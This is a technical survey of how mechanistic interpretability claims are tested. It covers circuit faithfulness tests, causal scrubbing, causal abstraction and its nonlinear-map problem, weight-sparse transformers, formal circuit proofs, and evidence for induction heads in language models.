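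The minimality test compares the effect of removing a connection from the circuit with the effect of removing a useless one. To measure the effect of removing a useless connection, researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this thousands of times. The "Mary and John" circuit failed the test, and removing about 20% of its connections barely affected its faithfulness. About 50% of the date circuit's connections could be removed with similarly little effect.

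The random circuits in the sufficiency test are made of random paths from the model's input to its output. The researchers generated 100 at each size, and a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the usual 5% level. The name and date circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and documentation circuits beat ones containing 30%. These are good results, but random circuits are a weak baseline, since even a very large one may lack a connection the task needs. Comparison with a circuit that someone has searched for would be a much harder test.

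In the partial necessity test on the name and date tasks, ablating the whole model surprisingly did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers inserted values from a corrupted prompt but not when they inserted zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### A test of seven heads

A result from July 2026 seems to contradict the 87% figure. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a searchable database of what a network's components do. They checked it on GPT-2 small, using seven heads from the "Mary and John" circuit as a reference set. Patching these heads restored only 11.7% of the logit difference, compared with about 5% for seven random heads.

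The two percentages come from different experiments. Wang and colleagues kept all 26 heads, ablated the rest, and measured how much of the preference remained. Chouman and colleagues patched seven heads on 80 pairs of prompts and left the rest of the model running as before. If the answer depends on several heads acting together, as in the AND arrangement, patching a few of them will restore little even when every patched head belongs to the circuit.

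It is also unclear what the seven heads represent. Chouman and colleagues call them name movers from layers 7 to 9, but Wang and colleagues' three name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The circuit's heads in layers 7 and 8 are S-inhibition heads, as Chouman and colleagues label them elsewhere in their paper.

They infer that the computation is too spread out for any small set of heads to restore much of the preference. Zhang and Nanda's earlier result contradicts this. After replacing the repeated name, they recovered the whole effect by restoring only the heads that direct the name movers' attention. The 11.7% may therefore reflect the choice of heads and prompts as much as the structure of the circuit. A fair re-test would patch all 26 heads, or keep only the seven and ablate the others.

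Chouman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that individual heads cause the behaviour in GPT-2. They take their standard for such claims from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which they say requires that acting on the components reproduces the behaviour and that ablating them disrupts it. They met both requirements in a small image classifier. Amplifying eight filters chosen for a target class changed the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Setting the chosen filters to zero lowered accuracy by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for random filters.

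### Several explanations for one network

More prompts and better estimates can reduce some of this instability, but they can't reduce non-identifiability, where several explanations fit however much data there is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They trained these MLP-only networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1.

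An interpretability researcher can find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, or start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Both approaches gave more than one answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the network's internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match in several places.

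Two different algorithms can explain the same behavior. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can show which one the network uses. Changing the network's internal values might, because the algorithms have different intermediate steps. But in Méloux and colleagues' networks, more than one algorithm passed even tests of this kind.

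It is uncertain how far this extends to language models. A language model uses the same heads for many tasks, so evidence from other tasks might rule out some explanations. But it also has far more components from which to build rival circuits, and nobody can list all of those circuits. The two Llama circuits for dates, which share three connections and have nearly the same error, look like a real example of rival circuits. However, each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts, so they could also be different fragments of one larger circuit.

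### What remains without uniqueness

One reply is that a circuit doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it correctly predicts what interventions will do. Williams and colleagues take a similar view, that a decomposition should be judged by prediction and intervention. Joshi and colleagues make the reply more exact. They say the evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations that the tests so far cannot tell apart, and researchers can rely on whatever those explanations share. Ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation, but is "not yet a unique localisation". They compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

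This reply works for interventions where the rival circuits predict the same result. If either head A or head B is enough on its own to produce the answer, the circuits {A} and {B} both correctly imply that removing some third head will leave the answer intact. But {A} wrongly implies that the model will lose the answer if A is removed. So when two circuits fit equally well, the most useful next experiment is an intervention for which they predict different results.

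Non-uniqueness affects some of the five claims about a head more than others. Researchers can measure directly whether a head correlates with a behaviour or affects it, so these two claims hold however many circuits fit the evidence, although the size of the effect still depends on the prompts and the ablation. The claim that a head performs a stated step holds if every explanation that fits the evidence assigns it that step. Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for the claim that name movers copy names, because the test of their OV matrices supports it independently of the rest of the circuit.

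The claim that a head belongs to a circuit that accounts for the behaviour can also hold, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the head may be absent from another circuit that does equally well. The evidence is stronger for a head that appears in nearly all the circuits found from redrawn datasets than for one that appears in half of them, so Méloux and colleagues suggest that searches should report a distribution over possible circuits. A circuit is not the only account of the behaviour if another account passes the same tests. In a language model, failing to find another account is weak support for uniqueness, because no search can cover all the alternatives.

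## Testing the described algorithm

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the remaining parts are enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether the researcher has described those parts correctly. If Wang and colleagues had mislabelled every head in the "Mary and John" circuit, it would still have kept 87% of the model's preference, because the labels aren't used in the calculation. To test the description, an experimenter has to work out which changes inside the network should alter the output, and which should leave it unchanged, if the description is correct.

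### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to derive such changes mechanically from a hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph of simple computations and matches each one to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, a matched part's activation can be replaced with the one it has on any other input for which its computation gives the same value. An unmatched part should be irrelevant, so its replacement activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can at once, working backwards from the output.

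Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and should output "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the checks with "or". The third number and part C are irrelevant. To scrub the network on the input (5, 6, 7):

1. The right answer is "true", so pick another input with the answer "true", such as (8, 0, 4), to guide the next choices.
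2. On (8, 0, 4) the first check is true and the second is false. For A, pick any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, separately pick one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 9).
3. Compute A's activation from the 6, taking the other two numbers from a random input. Compute B's from the 3 in the same way.
4. Set C to its activation on a random input.
5. Let D compute its output from these activations, and compare it with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

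If the hypothesis is right, D receives one true check and one false one and still outputs "true". The experimenter repeats this for many inputs and compares the scrubbed network's average performance with the original's.

A wrong description can fail this test even when it predicts every output correctly. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Part A gives 1 if at least one input is 1, part B gives 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the network outputs 1 if A and B both give 1. A researcher wrongly believes that A detects "the first but not the second", that B detects "the second but not the first", and that the network outputs 1 if either part gives 1. A and B are sufficient to produce the network's output, so the circuit passes a faithfulness test even though the researcher's description is wrong.

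| Input | Inputs the researcher considers equivalent for A | Inputs the researcher considers equivalent for B | Scrubbed runs with the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2/3 |
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 5/9 |

For the input (1, 0), B may take its activation from the input (1, 1), where B is 0 instead of 1, which makes the output wrong. Over all four inputs, the scrubbed network is right 61% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. If the description were correct, the scrubbed network would always be right.

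A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single step permits almost no replacements, so it scores well without explaining anything. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If the first number were even whenever it was above 3 and odd otherwise, "greater than 3" and "even" would permit the same replacements.

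Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the sequence opens with "(" and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The researchers then added details of how the heads obtain this information. They scored each version on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with randomly shuffled labels. Adding the details for the first two heads gave 88%, adding those for the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so small errors could add up. For induction in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance, while a more elaborate one recovered 86%.

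It is unclear how good a score of 72% is. One of the method's creators wrote a few months later that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret these scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that the explanation was basically correct, but lower scores could mean anything from a few missing details to an explanation too incomplete to be useful. The same discussion includes a report that an explanation of a small model for modular arithmetic held up well under a similar test.

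Scores can also be too high. The negative heads in the "Mary and John" circuit lower the correct name's logit. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing randomizes their outputs, which may improve the scrubbed model's performance. That gain can hide a loss caused by another omission. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

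Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the behaviour. An interchange intervention can also make a replacement that should change the answer, and the experimenter tests whether the network gives the new answer the algorithm predicts. In the example with three numbers, both checks are false for (1, 2, 7), so the answer is "false". The first check is true for (8, 0, 4). Setting that check to true in the algorithm changes the answer for (1, 2, 7) to "true". Copying A's activation from the run on (8, 0, 4) into the run on (1, 2, 7) should therefore make the network answer "true". Copying B's activation should change nothing, because the second check is false for both inputs.

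This test is activation patching in which the described algorithm is used to predict the answer after each swap. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory behind the test as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it faithfully simplifies the network's computation, so that intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

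Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes a practical limitation of the early versions, which is that researchers had to guess which activations matched each variable. With a wrong guess, they might miss structure that the network really has. Distributed alignment search replaces the guess with a search. It learns a reversible map φ that rewrites a layer's activation vector h in new coordinates and assigns some of them to the variable. Each swap then has three steps:

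1. Compute φ(h) for both the base input and the source input.
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base vector with those from the source.
3. Apply the inverse map φ⁻¹ and let the network continue from the result.

In the standard version, φ is linear, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

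### What an unrestricted map can do

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proved that without a restriction on φ, almost any algorithm for a task can be an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some activation in each layer can produce each output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

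If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough φ can compute the value of any of the algorithm's variables from them. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The test can therefore succeed even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because φ and φ⁻¹ can do the computation instead.

Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can be learned in practice. They gave the "Mary and John" task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested a simple algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same or reverse order. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was near perfect even in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. On a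 simpler task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, the most complex map exceeded 80% interchange accuracy in an untrained network.

Not every algorithm fitted in practice. On the equality task, an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed near 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. They also note that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Their high scores came from testing maps on new sentences with names seen in training. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low.

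Restricting φ to linear maps is another possible answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but they cannot formally justify the restriction. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. And if a network does store some information nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it.

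Causal abstraction therefore needs controls much like those for a linear probe. A map that works equally well on an untrained network is little evidence of what training produced, and one that fails on new names doesn't support a general description of the algorithm. Causal scrubbing doesn't learn a map, but the researcher can still choose any equivalent rewriting of the network's graph. For example, the researcher can split an MLP's output into an arbitrary function of its input and a remainder, then call the remainder irrelevant.

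### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can train models whose computations are easier to describe, instead of searching for descriptions of ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

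They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. To find a circuit, they gave every node a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its average activation over the training data. A node can be as small as one neuron or one entry of a head's query vector. They trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes, then took the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

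The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another gives a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector's signal to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote.

Gao and colleagues could better test their description of another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens. If this description is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Open brackets in an earlier comment also made the full model close too many. The description predicts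 both errors on new inputs, which a list of important nodes could not do.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. They tested this by allowing each node only two values, so that all its activations on one side of a threshold became identical. The circuits for some tasks still worked, but many circuits didn't work as well as before, partly because some nodes carry information in the size of their activation. For example, a node in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside one list and inside two nested lists.

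Causal scrubbing also requires that an irrelevant node can be set to any activation it has on the training data. Gao and colleagues tested only the average activation (mean ablation), and in early experiments the full requirement was much harder to meet. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unrealistic activations usually harm performance. That seems plausible, but a fixed average also removes variation that might have disrupted the circuit, so the test can still be too easy. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of the team, goes further and says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available metrics.

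### Proofs about a circuit

Most of these tests sample inputs and report an average. A formal verifier can instead prove that a property holds for every case in a stated domain, or return a counterexample. In Somani's (2026) *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a simple program for choosing between single and double quotes agreed with a circuit from Gao and colleagues' work on every example used to select it. The verifier then found a three-token input on which the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double quote.

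Somani also tried to find exact circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. A 17-connection circuit for closing quotes was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. Choosing between square and curly closing brackets required all 144 attention heads for an exact score on 512 new prompts. An almost perfect circuit is not enough for a proof, so Somani changed the model to make a proof possible.

The modified model uses a form of attention that can give a token exactly zero weight, and simpler, piecewise-linear neurons. Somani then removed layer normalisation and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that choose where to attend based on the tokens and their positions. Retraining the whole model restored its accuracy but let it bypass the programs. Somani therefore adjusted only the matrices that read and write the program heads' information, and froze every other parameter. With the program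 heads removed, the model behaves exactly as it did before this adjustment, so the adjustment cannot have created a new bypass.

The final circuit has three connections, running from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to program head 7.11, and from that head to the logits. Somani verified it on 1,280 fixed prompts, half of which require a single quote and half a double quote.

| Property | What Somani proved for the circuit |
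|---|---|
| Equivalence | It chooses the same quote as a simple reference program on all 1,280 prompts. |
| Invariance | Changes declared irrelevant to the task do not alter its choice between these prompts. |
| Necessity | Removing any one of the three connections changes its choice on 640 prompts. |
| Robustness | No change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final residual stream alters its choice. |

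The first property needs no special proof method, since anyone can run 1,280 prompts. Robustness does, because infinitely many small changes are possible. Let m be the logit of the chosen quote minus that of the other, and let u and v be their unembedding vectors. If each entry of the stream changes by at most ε, the difference can fall by at most ε Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|. The choice is therefore safe if

m > ε Σᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

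This formula works because Somani removed the final layer normalisation. The smallest change that could alter any of the 1,280 choices was about 0.015 per entry, so changes of up to 0.01 per entry would not alter any of them.

The proof establishes these properties for an exact mathematical copy of the circuit, and only for the prompts on the list. Somani reports a short artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The proof covers only the choice between two quote tokens, so the full model might prefer a third token. It also does not show that the original attention heads computed what the programs now compute.

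A part of the circuit can also be necessary within the circuit without being necessary in the model. When Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 before installing any programs, the model still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The final model did equally well with both program heads removed. Another route can usually produce the right quote, although the proof correctly shows that every connection matters when the circuit runs alone.

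Changing the model worsens its performance. On ordinary web text, Somani's baseline had a perplexity of about 23.0 (lower is better), compared with 25.6 for the final model. Removing layer normalisation accounted for little of this increase. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

In both approaches, the model studied also differs from the model people use. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapping the change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose a single quote after a double one. This suggests that the two models share a representation of quote type, but it doesn't show that the ordinary model uses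 the rest of the sparse circuit.

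## How the induction mechanism is tested in particular heads

Induction is a good algorithm to test for because it is short and a very small model can run it. Researchers have looked for its matching and copying steps in the weights of small models, measured the resulting behaviour on random tokens, and replaced parts of the computation to see which ones the model needs to predict repeated text.

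### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that has only attention heads. They first looked for first-layer heads whose output reaches the keys of second-layer heads. If P is the OV matrix of an earlier head and W_QK is the QK matrix of a later one, the strength of the K-composition between them is

‖W_QK P‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖P‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is high when the later head's keys depend on the directions in which the earlier head writes. After subtracting the value that random matrices would give, they found strong K-composition with only one first-layer head. That head attends mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads that read from it are the induction heads.

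They later found a bug in the code behind this comparison. The corrected results still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism therefore does not fully explain the induction heads even in this model.

Strong K-composition shows that the later head reads what the earlier head wrote, but not that it looks for equal tokens. To test that, Elhage and colleagues multiplied together all the matrices along a path, which gives one matrix for the matching step and one for the copying step:

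matching: W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E

copying: W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Both products have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In "The cat sat. The cat", the matching entry for "cat" and "cat" is how much the current "cat" adds to the attention score of a position whose previous token was "cat". The copying entry for "sat" and "sat" is how much full attention to "sat" raises the logit of "sat". If the head performs induction this way, the diagonal entries of both matrices, which pair each token with itself, should mostly be large and positive.

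With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if

M v = λ v

For the copying matrix, v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A convenient summary is

Σλ / Σ|λ|

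which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. The calculation is cheap because each head in the model works with vectors of only 64 entries. Reversing the order of multiplication turns the huge matrix into one of 64 by 64 with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The result could easily have gone against the hypothesis, even though the researchers had selected these heads by their K-composition and then examined the same connection again. A large K-composition value doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, and it doesn't involve the later head's OV matrix.

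The eigenvalue test can still pass a matrix that doesn't copy every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. Attending to A changes the logits of A and B by −1 and +3, and attending to B changes them by −2 and +4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the summary score is 1, the maximum, but this head promotes B whichever token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and describe positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying on average. Copying alone is also too common to identify an induction head. In their one-layer model, which cannot perform induction, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy.

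Another limitation is that the matching matrix describes only one term in the attention score, and other terms might outweigh it on real text. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct check in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's performance survived. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of it. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token when there was no match, preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches on two successive tokens added another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depends on something that even the broader rule leaves out.

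### Scoring a head on repeated random tokens

For the behavioural test, the experimenter writes out a sequence of N random tokens twice and records the attention a(i, j) that each position i pays to each earlier position j. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the prefix-matching score, which they call the induction score, as

I = 1/(N−1) · Σ a(i, i−N+1), with i running from N+1 to 2N−1

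Position i in the second copy holds the same token as position i−N in the first, so position i−N+1 comes just after that token's earlier occurrence. For the sequence A B C A B C, N is 3 and the sum has two terms. The attention values below are invented.

| Attending from | A (1) | B (2) | C (3) | A (4) | B (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second A (4) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Second B (5) | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.10 |

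The score is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly would score (1/4 + 1/5)/2, or about 0.23, which is high for a head that favors no token. Longer sequences remove this problem. With the 1,000 tokens Bajaj and colleagues used, such a head would score about 0.0007.

Olsson and colleagues tested heads on 25 random tokens repeated four times, leaving out the most common and the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. They put a special start token in front because some heads that match prefixes on real text got misleadingly low scores without it. These heads presumably need somewhere to attend when they find no match.

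A separate copying score measures how much the head's output favors the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues took the head's direct contribution to the logits, subtracted the average over the vocabulary and kept only the increases. They then compared the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sequence. The score runs from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token.

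Testing a head on random tokens rules out a common alternative explanation for its behavior. Many heads in one-layer models attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and copy them. Such a head may look like an induction head when the text is a novel, where names recur in predictable places, but nothing would make it favor the right position in a random list.

A head can still get a high prefix-matching score without using the induction mechanism. For example, a head that always attends two positions back gets a perfect score on A B C A B C. This is less likely with long sequences, and varying the sequence length between tests would reveal such a head.

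A more realistic alternative is a head that attends to whatever token the model is already predicting. Suppose an induction head in layer 5 has raised the logit of B. A head in layer 10 might detect that prediction, attend to the earlier B and copy it, which would give it high scores on both tests even though it never compared any tokens. A copy-suppression head, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, should produce the same attention pattern with the opposite effect. The copying score would distinguish the suppression head from a true induction head, but not the layer-10 copier. Ablating the layer-5 head could expose the copier, because it would then have no prediction to detect.

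### Matching by position

Even a head that does find the match itself may not use a previous-token head, since it may work with position codes, as Olsson and colleagues suspected of some heads in GPT-2. Let m be the position of the earlier occurrence of the current token, and pₘ its position code. An earlier head with OV matrix R attends to m and writes R pₘ at the current position. The part of the later head's attention score that matters is then

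(R pₘ)ᵀ W_QK pⱼ

For induction, this value has to be largest at j = m + 1. A QK matrix can achieve this because it can apply a rotation, and position codes can have a regular, wave-like form in which moving one place forward is a rotation. Researchers call this Q-composition because the match runs through the later head's query.

Both mechanisms can produce the same attention pattern, and so the same score, but the head should respond differently under each when an experimenter changes the earlier head's output. In "The cat sat. The cat", the current "cat" is at position 6 and the earlier one is at position 2.

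| Change | If the head matches predecessors | If the head matches positions |
|---|---|---|
| At position 3, replace the record of "cat" with a record of another token | Attention to position 3 falls | No change |
| At position 6, replace the copied position code 2 with the code 4 | No change | Attention moves from position 3 to position 5 |

Researchers can make a similar comparison by path patching into the keys and queries separately. Wang and colleagues found that only the keys mattered in the "Mary and John" circuit, which supports the previous-token mechanism for that circuit's induction heads on that task. Other heads in GPT-2 may use positions.

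Most recent language models use rotary position encoding, which applies position information inside each head when it compares queries and keys and does not add position codes to the residual stream. These models therefore cannot use the positional mechanism in this form. This makes the previous-token account more plausible for them, but it does not show which earlier heads take part or whether MLPs contribute to the match.

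### Causal scrubbing of two induction heads

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood Research tested the standard account in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and a previous-token head, 0.0, from their attention patterns. They then replaced the activations in parts of the computation with activations from another text, which should not hurt the model's performance if those parts are irrelevant.

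They measured predictions on web text, but only after tokens for which induction is usually a better guide than the frequencies of token pairs. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. If L is the loss under a hypothesis, the share recovered is

(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The first hypothesis was the simple account of induction, in which the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together, and refined the hypothesis five times.

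| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include all first-layer heads, with attention that ignores the current text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Let four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token, and restrict the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
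| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account did worst on the queries. It assumes that the induction head computes its query from the current token's embedding alone. But three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to the current token and its earlier copies. These copies all have the same embedding, so the heads add a transformed version of it to the residual stream, and the induction heads use that in their queries. Leaving these heads out of the hypothesis therefore removes much of the information in the queries.

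Letting the heads run normally recovered 91%, but this hypothesis explains little about what they do. The next version treated heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they attended only to the current token, and it still recovered 86%. Redwood Research preferred this version despite its lower score because it was more specific.

The last refinement concerned the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In one example, the apostrophe in "I've" took up two tokens, and the head attended from "ve" back to "I", skipping both. It also behaved unusually after "a" and "an", and on full stops. Separating ordinary positions from unusual ones raised the total to 89%.

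In every row of the table, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and Redwood Research measured 35%. This makes sense if each error weakens the heads by its own factor, because a correct prediction requires the right query, key and value at once. A description can therefore be mostly right about each part and still fail badly as a whole.

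The 79% for keys is compatible with Scherlis's 99% for a previous-token head because the two tests measured different things. Scherlis idealised where the previous-token head attends and left the rest of the model alone. The scrubbing experiment also removed everything that other heads and the embeddings contributed to the induction heads' keys. A head can attend almost exclusively to the previous token without being the only source of information for the match.

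Even 89% is evidence mainly about which inputs the induction heads need. The hypotheses specify which connections and positions matter, but not what the heads compute from the information, so a head that used the same inputs in some other way could get the same score. The eigenvalue test is more informative about the computation, since it checks whether the weights favour equal tokens. The percentages also depend on which predictions are tested, and Redwood Research notes that they are lower when the test includes all tokens.

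### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

The experiments above use a fully trained model, so they can't show why the parts of the circuit develop together or which part delays the others. In 2024, researchers addressed both questions by clamping, which means holding some activations at chosen values throughout training while the model learns everything else.

A simple calculation shows why this is useful. Suppose r measures how well the previous-token head writes its records, q how well the induction head matches on them, and c how well it copies. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the benefit to the model is

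benefit = r × q × c

If r, q and c all start at 0.1, the benefit is their product, 0.001. Improving c to 0.2 adds only another 0.001, so the training signal for improving copying is weak. If the experimenter clamps r and q at 1, the same improvement in c adds 0.1, a hundred times as much. The model may then quickly learn to copy, and the experimenter can study that step separately from the other two. The experimenter can isolate either of the other steps by clamping a different pair.

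Researchers commonly suspect that this kind of interaction explains why induction heads tend to appear suddenly during training, since neither head seems useful for prediction without the other. Earlier studies tracked correlations between the parts' activations as a model trained. Clamping gives better evidence of which parts depend on which, because the experimenter controls one part directly. The 2024 experiments used it to separate the subcircuits that must form before an induction head works.

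However, clamping doesn't identify the mechanism of a head in another model. If training is faster with an ideal previous-token pattern, a model can use that pattern, but a model trained without the clamp might learn induction another way, such as by matching position.

### What the full claim requires

To claim that a head performs induction through a previous-token head, a researcher needs evidence for the behaviour, for each step and for the connection between the two heads. The table compares the evidence from small attention-only models and from models with MLPs.

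| Requirement | Attention-only models | Models with MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends to the right position on repeated random tokens | Yes | Yes, in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The head raises the logit of the token it attends to | Yes, from behaviour and weights | Yes from behaviour, but to very different degrees |
| A particular earlier head supplies the record through K-composition | Yes, from weights | Path patching supports it in GPT-2 small, on one task |
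| The described inputs are enough for the head to work | Up to 89% in one model | Not settled by the experiments above |
| Removing the head harms induction more than removing other heads does | Ablation shows a large effect | Yes, for groups of heads in several models |

The third requirement is the hardest to meet in models with MLPs, because an MLP between the two heads may transform the record before the induction head reads it, and no fixed matrix describes that transformation. Path patching can show that the connection matters, but not how the weights implement it.

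Bajaj and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on the last requirement. They tested Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated a word from the middle of the list. The researchers measured the probabilities each model assigned to the next word, averaged over 5,000 orderings. In most of the models, the word that had followed the repeated one was the most likely of the listed words, as expected from induction. Base Mistral assigned a higher probability to the repeated word itself, and the Llama models favored the following word only slightly.

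They then removed heads in order of their induction scores. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the probability of the following word was 0.42% with one head removed and 0.02% with 100 removed. In Mistral it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. As a control, they removed random heads from outside the top 300. This usually raised the probability, which shows that the fall doesn't simply come from damaging the model. In Llama and Qwen, removing high-scoring heads also did more harm than removing random ones when the models had to copy lists of 14 letters after seeing examples.

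The probabilities were low even before most of the heads were removed, so the experiment measures a weak preference. A single repeated word in a random list is little evidence that the rest of the sequence will repeat.

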